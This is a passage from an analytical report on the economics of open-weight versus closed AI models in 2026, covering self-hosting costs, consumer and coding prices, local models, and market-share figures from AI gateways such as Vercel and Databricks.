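| Users with a pilot project | 60% | 65% |
| Users running them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Production rate across company sizes | 53% to 57% | 54% at small companies, 73% at large ones |

Developers also cited a lack of specialised support (22%), and only 12% reported no major challenges. Mozilla breaks these answers down by region but not by company size. Security and compliance worried 39% of developers in South Asia, compared with 18% in Greater China.

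According to Mozilla, developers who had given up on open models cited cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them, but cited operational problems more often. This suggests that companies give up on open models more because of the upkeep than the expense.

SlashData argues that money and expertise can't be the main barrier, because large companies have more of both but don't get open models into production much more often than small ones. It concludes that open models need better tools. That may be right, but large companies also tend to have stricter security reviews and more old systems to connect to, which could offset their advantages. The gap may also exist because open models are free to download and so attract more people who are only experimenting. SlashData's article doesn't separate developers who run models themselves from those who pay a host, so readers can't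 tell how much of the gap comes from self-hosting.

### When control is worth paying for

Some companies self-host even though it costs more. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that much of the interest in open models is about control over where data goes, how the model behaves and what happens if a supplier disappears or changes its terms. Falconer, a vice-president at the data software company Confluent, says healthcare, legal and financial companies often can't send data to an outside API. Kulp likewise reports that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that another attraction is avoiding the risk that an AI developer will build a competing product.

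If the law or a contract rules out every outside supplier, a company has to compare the cost of self-hosting with the value of the work, not with the price of an API. Kummer's server would cost about $497,000 for a year of continuous use. If staff time costs $90 an hour, K3 would have to save about 5,500 hours that year to cover the expense, or roughly the full-time work of three people. A hospital or bank with thousands of employees might save that much time, and many such organizations would need only a much smaller model.

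Businesses can sometimes get the privacy they need without owning the hardware. Kummer notes that documents sent to a rented server go to one infrastructure company the buyer chooses, while API requests go to the model's developer and possibly a gateway as well. Renting may satisfy a customer who objects to AI developers seeing its data, but it would not meet a rule that data must stay in the building.

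A company can also pay a local provider, which is an option between those two. *Put the Model in the Basement* (Dubach, 2026) outlines a business in Zurich that would run 64 GPUs for banks, drug companies and government bodies that need their data to stay in Switzerland. It would cost $7 million to set up and $370,000 a month to run, and customers would pay 15,000 to 50,000 Swiss francs a month. With the set-up cost spread over four years, each GPU would cost about $11 an hour, compared with the $7.10 that Kummer paid. Customers would get guaranteed Swiss storage, the right to audit the provider and a way to leave if it failed. These figures are assumptions for a business that doesn't exist yet, but they give some idea of the premium for local hosting.

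Companies can protect themselves more easily against losing a model. DeepSeek has retired several models in 2026, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for three weeks. A company that has the weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. But another host can also keep an open model available, as Doubleword did with a model that DeepSeek had retired. A buyer worried about withdrawals can use a host, keep a copy of the weights, and self-host only if every host drops the model.

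Control over changes matters most to companies that have to retest their software whenever a model changes. Suppose a company faces two forced changes a year, and each takes 400 hours of engineering at $90 an hour, or $36,000. Avoiding both would save $72,000, which would cover a year's rent on Patil's H100 (about $61,000) but not on Kummer's server. These savings could justify self-hosting for a company that relies on a small, stable model, if it already has the staff.

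Falconer warns that a company running an open model takes over safety work that a closed developer would otherwise do, and that fine-tuning on a few examples can undo a model's safety training. He thinks most companies should use a host, and that self-hosting makes sense for companies that have AI at the centre of their business and the scale and expertise to run a model well.

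## What individual users gain

Individuals use open models in chat apps such as DeepSeek's, in other companies' apps (usually without knowing it), and on their own computers or phones. People who only chat save little, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have free versions. Programmers who pay by the token can save the most, though a subscription to a closed model is sometimes cheaper.

### How many people use open-model assistants

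The big closed assistants have very large audiences. The table gives worldwide app figures for October 2026 from *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a ranking of AI apps by the Chinese research firm 非凡产研. Revenue covers only purchases through Apple's and Google's app stores, so it excludes web subscriptions.

| Assistant | Monthly app users | App-store revenue | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
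| ChatGPT | 1,547 million | $480 million | $0.31 |
| Gemini | 667 million | $7 million | $0.01 |
| Claude | 124 million | $105 million | $0.84 |

*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) excludes Chinese Android app stores, so it can't give a fair total for DeepSeek or Kimi. Web traffic suggests that DeepSeek has a large audience. According to The Decoder's summary of the ranking, DeepSeek was the fourth most visited AI website in January 2026, two places above Claude, but only 13th among mobile apps. Claude has grown quickly since then, so their order may have changed.

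Much of DeepSeek's audience is probably outside the United States. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) reports that American use collapsed after the burst of publicity in early 2025. QuestMobile, which measures app use in China, found that DeepSeek users there opened the app an average of 65.9 times in September 2026, second only to ByteDance's Doubao at 72.0. They also spent more time in it than users of rival assistants spent in theirs.

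ChatGPT has lost market share, mainly to Gemini, another closed assistant (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

### What people pay to chat

Closed assistants have free tiers, and their main plans cost about $20 a month. The British prices below come from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (2026). The American prices for Claude's larger plans come from Rodrigues and date from spring 2026.

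| Option | Monthly price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, free | Nothing | Mostly smaller models, with usage limits |
| Google's cheapest plan | £4.49 | Less use than the main plan |
| ChatGPT Go | £6.99 | May include adverts |
| Main plan from any of the three | About £20 | Claude Fable 5.2 costs extra |
| Claude's larger plans | $100 or $200 | Usage limits still apply |
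| DeepSeek's chat app | Nothing | Only DeepSeek's own models |

People can use the free versions for as long as they like. Vonk (2026) explains in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT's free users get unlimited chat with a light model and limited access to the rest. They can enter about 12 pages of text at a time, compared with 40 on a paid plan and 250 on the most expensive one. Claude's free version includes most of the extras, such as file uploads and memory across chats, while ChatGPT's includes the fewest.

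Companies can afford to give light users free answers from small models because those answers cost only a few cents a week per user. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At December 2026 list prices, a month of answers costs $0.21 with OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, and $0.27 with the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $16.80, close to the price of a subscription. Light users who already get free answers would therefore save no money by switching to an open-weight model.

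The great majority of ChatGPT users pay nothing. If everyone who paid through an app store in October had spent $20, there would have been 24 million of them, or 1.6% of the app's users. The true share of paying users is higher because some people pay on the web or choose a cheaper plan.

People who already pay $20 a month have more to gain. Someone who finds DeepSeek's free app good enough can cancel and save $240 a year. They may also be able to switch to a closed assistant's free version, which *Free vs. paid AI* (Komando, 2026) describes as better than most people think. Velasco gave up a $5 plan in October for a free alternative and still uses Gemini (*I canceled Google AI Plus after the downgrade*, 2026). That plan included a better model and 400 gigabytes of online storage, and an open-model chat app doesn't replace the storage.

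Open-model assistants have limits too. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

### Coding by the token or by subscription

Coding agents use far more text than chat does, so the price per token matters much more. Hummingbird Labs' *i like deepseek and Qwen* (2026) publishes one developer's full bill. On 17 May the developer used 66 million tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 93% of them cached input and 1% output. That day's usage cost $2.53 at a promotional price. The table applies December's list prices to the same tokens, assuming every model would have needed the same number.

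| Model | Weights | Cost of the day's coding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $1.23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $1.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $21.43 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $27.59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $73.38 |

Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about $9 an hour with Fable and 15 cents with DeepSeek. These models differ greatly in ability. Luna again costs almost as little as DeepSeek.

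Published estimates can make these amounts look larger. *Replacing Claude with DeepSeek V4 in Claude Code* puts the cost of 100 million tokens at $848 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $10.52 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those totals are right only if about 30% of the tokens are output. With 1% output, as in the developer's bill, both would be much lower.

The Danish programmer DHH (David Heinemeier Hansson) compared models by having them translate a software library from Python into Rust. Wallstreetcn's *同一个编程任务：最贵模型550美元，DeepSeek只要23美元* reports that Claude Fable took 45 minutes and cost $550, while DeepSeek's Pro model took 2 hours 45 minutes and cost $23, with identical results. But two other closed models, GPT Sol and Grok, did the job in about an hour and a half for a tenth of Fable's price. Compared with them, DeepSeek saved roughly $32 and took 75 minutes longer. The saving is worthwhile if the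 agent works unattended, but not if a programmer earning $90 an hour has to wait for it. The comparison covers only one job, which came with tests and an existing program to copy.

However, most individuals who code a lot with closed models buy a subscription instead of paying list prices, and heavy users get far more than they pay for. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT plan could cost as much as $14,000 through the API. Someone who used the plan that fully would pay about a seventieth of the list price. In the table above, DeepSeek's price is about a sixtieth of Fable's, so the subscriber would get a similar bargain on a stronger model. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, doubts that such generous plans make financial sense for the companies selling them, so they may not last.

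The better choice therefore depends on how much someone codes:

- Casual builders mostly spend $2 to $10 a month on DeepSeek, according to Rodrigues, so they save $10 to $18 compared with a $20 Claude plan.
- The developer behind *The Month I Swapped Claude for DeepSeek* kept hitting the usage limits of a $200 Claude plan, and did a month's work with DeepSeek for under $50.
- Hummingbird Labs' developer expected to spend about $166 a month on DeepSeek at a heavy pace, much more than the $39 Copilot plan then on sale. GitHub's later prices for Copilot made DeepSeek the better deal.

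Two of these three accounts relied on DeepSeek V4 Pro at a temporary discount, and DeepSeek has since retired it. Even so, open models have saved individuals the most money on pay-per-use coding, which has also attracted many users. DeepSeek's free agent software had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, according to *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026). They averaged about 60 million tokens each, close to the amount in the developer's bill, though some were presumably working for companies.

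### Models on a person's own computer

People can also run a small open model at home without paying per token or sending their conversations to anyone. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and the hosting company Together AI, tested more than 20 such models on about a million standalone questions. Half were real chat requests, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions on an Apple M4 Max computer, compared with 23.2% for the best local model of 2023.

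The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but no one could get that result at home. It counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, so a user would have to know in advance which model to choose for each question.

The best local model did much better on chat (88.9%) than on reasoning (64.9%). The chat score is fairly generous because an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, and counted ties as successes. People who used ChatGPT's best model had a stronger model to compare against. The main results cover only single questions, not the long conversations and tool use that make assistants useful for bigger jobs.

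Electricity costs very little. The study defines intelligence per watt as accuracy divided by power, so its figures imply the power the computer's graphics processor used:

power = accuracy / intelligence per watt = 0.713 / 0.00418 = about 170 watts

Running this model continuously for an hour a day would cost about $1 a month in electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting power for the rest of the computer. The hardware is the main expense, because the model needs 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

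A gaming graphics card is the usual alternative. The AI Bench priced Nvidia's RTX 4090 in June 2026 at about $1,700 used and $2,755 new. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a 14-billion-parameter model at about 70 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The site adds about $25 a month, apparently for electricity, which is more than a $20 monthly subscription and implies that the card runs at full power for around nine hours a day. At one hour a day, electricity would cost about $2.70 a month, and a used card that replaced a $20 plan would take just over eight years to pay for itself. Someone who already owns the card for games would save money from the first month.

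Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on one RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74% on GPQA's science questions in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 85% a few weeks later. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

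More recent evidence points to a longer lag. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that ran on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and that GPU was not necessarily one a consumer would buy. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. GLM-5.2 was already about three months behind the closed models when it came out in June 2026, so a home user would be getting abilities that closed models had nearly two years earlier.

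People who already own the hardware benefit from progress without paying for it. *The Hardware Stood Still* attributes the recent gains in home AI to better models and software, and describes enthusiasts running them on anything from new desktop AI machines to old gaming cards. Some uses don't need a powerful computer. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, in places with no signal, where a cloud assistant wouldn't work.

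### Whether apps pass on their savings

Many people who have never heard of open models use them through other companies' apps. In July 2026, Google's share of the tokens that personal assistants used on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's share more than tripled. The companies behind those assistants presumably switched to save money, but their costs alone don't show whether users paid less.

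Economists call the part of a cost change that reaches customers pass-through:

pass-through = fall in the user's price / fall in the company's cost per user

Users might not notice the savings even if a company passed them on in full. Suppose a user of a $10-a-month assistant uses two million tokens a month, three quarters of them input. At December prices, moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would save the company $0.60 a month on that user, so passing on the full amount would lower the price to $9.40. A company might more plausibly keep the price and raise usage limits, which would also benefit users but wouldn't appear in price comparisons.

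Many companies also had little savings to pass on to users. The median team on Vercel's gateway paid only 2.9% less per token in July than in June. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more. The teams whose costs rose this much had typically been paying less than the gateway's average. These figures cover every kind of application, so makers of personal assistants may have saved more.

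Subscription prices suggest that lower costs reach users mostly as better service rather than lower prices. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. ChatGPT's main plan still costs $20, as it did at the start of that period, but subscribers now get far stronger models. Users also gain from free versions and plans under £7, but closed developers offer these, and competition among those developers could explain them even without open models. Plans can also get worse, as when Google made its $5 plan less generous in October.

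The price of a companion app can have little to do with the cost of its model. Tipsy, which offers conversations with AI characters, took $18 million through app stores in October from 3.28 million users, or about $5.50 each. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model would cost about 38 cents a month for a user who sends 100 messages a day, if each message takes 2,000 tokens of input, 90% of it cached, and 150 of output. Tipsy may use a more expensive model, and it has other costs. But 非凡产研 suggests that people stay with such apps because leaving would interrupt their relationship with a character. If so, a company that runs one has little reason to cut its price when its model gets cheaper.

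Taboga makes a broader version of this argument, that open models shift profits between companies more than they eliminate them. Customers buy a complete service, so a company that controls the app, the brand or the customer's data can keep much of what it saves on the model. Taboga supports this with share prices and the history of open-source software, but doesn't measure what consumers pay. That would require tracking the same apps' prices and usage limits before and after they switched models. Without that evidence, the clearest savings for individuals come from cancelling a subscription they don't need or choosing a cheaper model for their own code.

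## How far open models have replaced closed ones

Open models now process most of the tokens on two of the best-known gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel's. They have a much smaller share of other business use, and most of the money still goes to closed models. The market has also grown very fast, so closed developers could lose share and still sell more. In July 2026, for example, open models gained seven percentage points of token share on Vercel's gateway, while tokens processed by closed models rose by about 43%.

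### Market shares

Vercel publishes the most detailed figures. Open models handled less than 10% of the tokens on its gateway in December 2025 and 11% in April 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a 29% share in June. The share then rose to 36% in July and 56% in August. Vaughan-Nichols notes a one-day record of 62% on 22 August. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the share exceeded 70% for the first time in the October index, which should refer to September because each index covers the previous month.

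Open models' share of spending rose later and by much less than their share of tokens. It stayed under 4% from April to June, then reached 8.6% in July and 14% in August. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the April token share as 13% instead of 11%, probably because Vercel revises its figures for earlier months.

OpenRouter's customers switched to open models sooner. Open models had about a fifth of tokens on OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data from mid-2025, and 69.1% of the tokens Tunguz could classify in June 2026. In early December, most of the ten busiest models were open. According to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, Chinese developers alone now have more than half of OpenRouter's use, up from about 2% in mid-2025. The 2% figure seems low, since DeepSeek was already the highest-earning open supplier and open models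 as a whole had a fifth of tokens.

Databricks has the best data on ordinary companies. Its index covers more than 10,000 organisations that use its gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Open models' share of the tokens these organisations sent to models hosted by Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. Tunguz, whose analysis the article cites, found that the share peaked at about 33% in September and then settled at around 31%.

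Surveys give lower numbers. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies and found that 13% of their workloads ran on open models, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo Ventures, the firm that ran the survey, put the share at 11% by the end of 2025.

Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, tracks what its customers spend on tokens and subscriptions. It found that 6.1% of firms that buy AI paid for a model-serving platform (a host or similar service). Fortune (2026) describes Ramp's data as a sign of at least a minor shift, but says OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate what American businesses buy.

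| Source | Whose use | Measure | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Customers of the gateway | Tokens | 21% in mid-2025, 69% in June 2026 |
| Vercel | Customers of the gateway | Tokens | 11% in April 2026, over 70% in September |
| Vercel | Customers of the gateway | Spending at list prices | Under 4% in June 2026, 14% in August |
| Databricks | Companies using its gateway | Tokens sent to models it hosts | 7% in July 2026, 31% in November |
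| Menlo Ventures | Surveyed companies | Workloads | 19% in late 2024, 11% in late 2025 |
| Ramp | Its customers that buy AI | Firms paying for a model-serving platform | 6% in summer 2026 |
| SlashData | Developers adding AI to apps | Developers with an open model in production | About 40% in May 2026 |

### Why the figures disagree

Timing explains some of the difference. Menlo's last figure predates the surge on Vercel's gateway by several months, so it doesn't contradict the 2026 data. Menlo also has a stake in Anthropic, though that doesn't make its survey wrong. In 2025, open models probably did lose share among large companies while gaining it on OpenRouter. Tully and colleagues blame the loss on a lack of breakthroughs from Western developers of open models, and many large companies avoided Chinese ones.

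Gateways attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them, so their figures probably overstate how far other buyers have moved to open models. They also carry a lot of consumer traffic. Consumer applications accounted for 43% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but only 26% of spending. Constellation Research cautions against treating one gateway's figures as shares of the whole market.

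Large contracts mostly bypass gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel. Anthropic gets 48% of its revenue through cloud partners, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. A bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account usually won't appear in the gateways' figures, so those figures understate how much closed models are used.

But the gateway figures also leave out much open-model use. On 4 November, 1.54 million people used DeepSeek's agent software and averaged about 60 million tokens each, for a total of 92 trillion. Sacra puts DeepSeek's volume on OpenRouter at 3 trillion tokens a day, about a thirtieth as much. Fireworks, an independent host, said in October 2025 that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day, while the four Chinese developers listed by Sacra together process about 6 trillion a day on OpenRouter. None of these figures include companies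 that run models on their own machines.

Downloads capture some of that hidden use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of who adopts open models, names Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI as the leaders of the open ecosystem. But downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because one company may download a model once and run it all year while another downloads it daily for automated tests.

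Vercel's definition of an open model leaves out four of those five leaders. Its token and spending shares count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, the four open developers that serve their own models on the gateway at scale. Vercel calls this conservative, and it mostly is. But because Vercel classifies by developer rather than by model, it can also count a model before its weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3 in July.

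Databricks classifies each model separately and includes Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. But its comparison of open and closed models covers only models that Databricks hosts, and leaves out traffic customers send through the same gateway to outside suppliers. If companies with their own Anthropic or OpenAI contracts send most of their closed-model work that way, open models' share of their total use is lower than 31%.

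Databricks also reports that the share of companies using a single supplier fell from 64% in July to 28% in early November. A company counts as using several suppliers if it has tried a second one even once since 20 July, so more companies qualify the longer the count runs, even if they don't keep using both. OpenAI and Anthropic count as two suppliers, so a company can use several without using an open model.

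Token share also differs from the share of work. Open models often need more tokens for the same job, and agents need more than chat. Kimi K3, for instance, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, largely because customers gave it long agent jobs. If open models used twice as many tokens per job as closed ones, the share of jobs *x* behind August's 56% token share would follow from:

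2*x* / (2*x* + 1 − *x*) = 0.56

This gives *x* = 0.39, so open models would have done 39% of the jobs with 56% of the tokens.

Spending shares have a different problem. Vercel and Databricks both use list prices, which overstates closed models' share if closed developers give bigger discounts.

Databricks' figure of about 31% is probably the best available estimate of open models' share of tokens at ordinary companies in late 2026. Vercel's figure of over 70% covers people who build applications and can easily change models, and Ramp's 6% is a share of firms, regardless of how much each one uses.

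### Lost share and lost work

If total use grows fast enough, closed models can lose share without losing any work. The change in closed-model use is:

growth of closed use = (1 + total growth) × (new closed share / old closed share) − 1

In July, total tokens on Vercel's gateway grew by 59%, while closed models' share of them fell from 71% to 64%. Closed models' token use therefore grew by 43% (1.59 × 64/71 − 1). Total spending grew by 37%, and closed models' share of it fell from about 96% to 91.4%, so spending on closed models grew by about 30%. Open models' token use nearly doubled, and spending on them roughly tripled.

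The next table sets total tokens in June at 100 and works out each developer's July volume from its published share.

| Developer | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 47 | +48% |
| Google | 24 | 17 | −29% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 20 | +98% |
| Four open developers | 29 | 57 | +97% |
| Everyone else | 5 | 17 | More than tripled |
| Total | 100 | 159 | +59% |

The "everyone else" group mixes closed models, such as xAI's Grok, with open ones that Vercel doesn't count as open, including Qwen. Even without this group, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together processed about 28% more tokens in July than in June, so use of closed models didn't fall that month.

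The number of tokens processed by closed models probably grew during the spring as well. Vercel reports that total tokens grew by 29% in June. In May, it reports, the price per token rose by almost 20% and spending grew more than twice as fast as volume, which implies that volume grew by less than about 25%. Total use therefore rose by 29% to 61% from April to June. Closed models' share fell from 89% to 71%, so their token volume rose by 3% to 29%.

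August is harder to judge because Kitson gives the shares and the 23.2% fall in the price per token, but not the growth in total use. The break-even points follow from the shares and the fall in price.

| If total tokens grew by | Closed tokens | Spending on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in June | −11% | −7% |
| 38% | −5% | No change |
| 45% | No change | +5% |
| 59%, as in July | +9% | +15% |

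If open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 56% to 70% in September, total use would have had to grow by 47% that month to keep the number of closed-model tokens level. To keep it level from July to September, total use would have had to more than double, growing by an average of 46% a month. In the three months before August, total use grew that fast only in July. The number of tokens that closed models processed may therefore have fallen between July and September, though spending on them could still have risen.

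The same calculation is more favorable to closed models on Databricks' gateway. Their share fell from 92.7% to 69.1% between July and early November, so their use grew if total tokens rose by more than 34% over those months. Total use on Vercel's gateway doubled in two months, so Databricks customers' use of closed models probably kept growing.

All these estimates share a weakness, which is that a gateway's traffic can grow without any increase in total AI use, because new customers join or existing ones move work to it from elsewhere. If a company starts sending its Claude requests through Vercel, for example, closed use on the gateway rises while total use of Claude stays the same. Closed use may therefore have grown less in the whole market than on the gateway.

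### Which closed models lost work

Google's cheap models lost the most. The company's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from 38% in April to 24% in June and 10.7% in July. Its token count fell by about 29% in July, even though the gateway's total grew by more than half.

Google's losses were concentrated in consumer applications, where customers had mainly used Gemini Flash. Google had 57% of personal-assistant tokens in June, and Vercel says most of the token share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek. Little spending shifted with the tokens because the work was already cheap. In coding, Google had almost no share to lose, with less than 2% of agents' tokens in June.

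But open models can't account for all of Google's decline. Across the whole gateway, Google lost about 13 percentage points of token share in July, while the four open developers gained seven, OpenAI gained between two and three, and smaller developers gained about six. Part of Google's earlier volume may also have been temporary. Vercel reported that Google's share of spending jumped from 8% in March to 21% in April as customers took up Gemini Flash, and later described the fall in June as a reversal of that surge.

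Closed developers can also win work that goes to low-priced models, as OpenAI has. Its token volume nearly doubled in July, and 85% of the added tokens went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. The average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level, so spending on OpenAI's models rose by only about 15%. In early September, OpenAI's small Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers spent about a ninth as much on them.

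Anthropic kept the expensive work. Spending on its models grew by about 46% in July, faster than total spending on the gateway, although its share of tokens fell by two percentage points. Its models accounted for 64% of spending in August, and Kitson reports that they have accounted for at least 61% every month since December.

Anthropic's most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, lost a lot of work in August, but mainly to another Anthropic model. Its share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. Unless total spending grew at least 2.7-fold, spending on Fable fell. Nine in ten of the teams using Fable cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Fable's decline alone therefore doesn't show that open models replaced it.

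The average price of closed tokens, calculated from the published shares, rose by about 5% in August, even though many Fable users had moved to a cheaper model. Cheap work on closed models therefore seems to have left the gateway, or at least grown more slowly than expensive work.

### How much open use is new

Most of the growth in open models' use in July can't have come from a fall in the use of closed developers' models. On the table's scale, the four open developers gained 28 units of use, while Google, the only named closed developer to shrink, lost seven. Even if every token Google lost went to an open model, that would account for only a quarter of the increase.

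The other three quarters weren't necessarily new demand, because open models can take work from closed ones without closed use falling. Some customers may have moved work from Claude to Kimi while others started enough new projects with Claude that Anthropic's total still rose. Open models may also have won projects that would have gone to closed models if no good open model had existed.

Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted", meaning that K3 took little work from Moonshot's older models. By the last week of July, K3 processed 82% of all Kimi tokens, while the volume of Moonshot's other Kimi models fell slightly. Some of the work that was new to Moonshot had previously gone to closed developers.

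Low prices create extra use as well as moving existing work. In July, open tokens on Vercel's gateway cost about a seventh as much as frontier tokens. If use depends on price with a constant elasticity, the part of open use that would have existed at closed prices is:

part that would exist anyway = (open price / closed price)^(size of the elasticity)

| Fall in use for each 1% rise in price | Part that would exist at closed prices | New use created by the low price |
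|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 62% |
| 1.0% | 14% | 86% |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI models as a whole. Demirer and colleagues estimated about 1.1 for switching between hosts of the same model and expect total demand to respond much less. That makes the first two rows more plausible than the third, but a sevenfold price difference is far larger than ordinary price changes. Between a third and two thirds of open use could be new, and the evidence is too weak to narrow that range.

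Jesse Zhang, whose company Decagon runs mostly on open models, suggests that open models can keep taking work without reducing the use of closed ones. Companies move mature applications to lighter, cheaper models, but new and difficult projects start on frontier models and replace that work, so total spending on frontier models holds up, according to The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War*.

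Suppose closed models process 100 units of work a month. Each month, a tenth of that work moves to open models and new projects add 20 units. Closed use rises to 110 the next month, even though 10 units moved to open models. It keeps growing toward 200, where the 20 units leaving each month would equal the 20 arriving. If companies then started moving a fifth of their closed work each month, closed use would fall back toward 100.

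AT&T fits this account because it looks for applications that have run on a closed model for more than a year. If the account is right, closed developers depend on a steady supply of work that open models can't yet do. If open models became good enough for new projects, closed developers would lose new work as well as existing work.

### How quickly users leave each model

Users of both open and closed models soon switch to newer ones. By November, most traffic on Vercel's gateway ran on models less than two months old, according to Cawley. Cawley reports that a model's use has a half-life of six weeks, which would leave a quarter of it after three months and about 5% after six.

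Turnover may have been slower in the summer. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that hadn't been there six months earlier, and the other 19% ran on older models. If the older models' share shrank at a steady rate over those 26 weeks, its half-life was about 11 weeks. The comparison is rough because a model's share can fall as the gateway grows, even if nobody stops using the model.

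Much of the switching is between models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet models' traffic by its first full month, and GLM 5.2 had 76% of Z.ai's tokens for June even though it came out halfway through the month.

Open developers also lose users to one another. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek led early on OpenRouter, MiniMax and Kimi overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026, and models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the order again. Even a large loss of share may therefore be temporary for closed developers. Google's share of Vercel's spending nearly tripled in one month before it fell, and an attractive new Gemini model could win back much of the cheap work.

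Switching is easy on the gateway partly because its largest users already work with many models. Teams that sent at least 10 million requests in April regularly used 35 models on average, compared with three for teams that sent 1,000 to 10,000. Large users have therefore already done much of the work needed to add another model. A company with one application and one supplier will probably move more slowly, so the six-week half-life is a poor guide to how fast it might leave.

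### Closed developers' revenue

Open models haven't replaced Anthropic's business as a whole, since its revenue grew rapidly while they were gaining share. Latent Space gives the growth rate in Anthropic's share-sale filing as 1,400%, which would mean that revenue reached fifteen times its earlier level. In October, *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reported that revenue was still rising fast but more slowly than before.

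The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth is weak evidence that open models have begun to replace closed ones. A company can't keep multiplying its revenue by fifteen, so growth would have slowed anyway. Anthropic's customers also moved to its own cheaper models, as Fable's users did in August, which reduces revenue even if they send as much work.

If the 1,400% covers one year, revenue grew by an average of 25% a month. Spending on Anthropic's models through Vercel's gateway grew much faster in July, by 46%. One strong month can differ a lot from a yearly average, but the gap is also consistent with the suspicion that gateways are growing faster than the market because companies are moving existing traffic to them.

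OpenAI's total revenue is a worse measure of displacement because much of it comes from ChatGPT, whose subscribers aren't choosing models on a gateway. Growth in subscriptions could hide a fall in API revenue. API revenue could also fall because customers chose cheaper OpenAI models, as many did in July. Measuring displacement requires data on how much work open and closed models each do.

### Data that would settle the question

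If Vercel and Databricks published monthly token totals alongside the shares they report, anyone could calculate whether use of closed models had fallen on those gateways. Separate totals for each price tier would show whether the losses had spread from cheap closed models to expensive ones.

Reliably measuring how far open models have replaced closed ones across the whole market would require data on the same companies over time. The data would need to include each company's token use and spending, at actual rather than list prices, across gateways, clouds, direct contracts and its own machines. It would also need to include the number of completed tasks and show which kinds of task existed before the company adopted an open model. If closed-model use on existing tasks fell at companies that adopted open models but held steady at similar companies that did not, that would be good evidence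 of displacement.

Vercel may already have the data to test whether customers treat open models as substitutes for closed ones. Claude Fable 5 disappeared from its gateway on 12 June and stayed offline for the rest of the month. In the four days before it disappeared, customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. GLM 5.2, an open model, became available on 16 June. Vercel's records would show whether Fable's users moved to an open model while Fable was offline or went back to Opus.

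## Whether open models push down the prices of closed ones

Open models probably help keep small and mid-range closed models cheap, but they haven't made the best closed models cheaper. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic both cost more in December 2026 than at the start of the year. The effect of open models on any closed price is hard to isolate, because computing also got cheaper over the same period and closed developers compete with one another.

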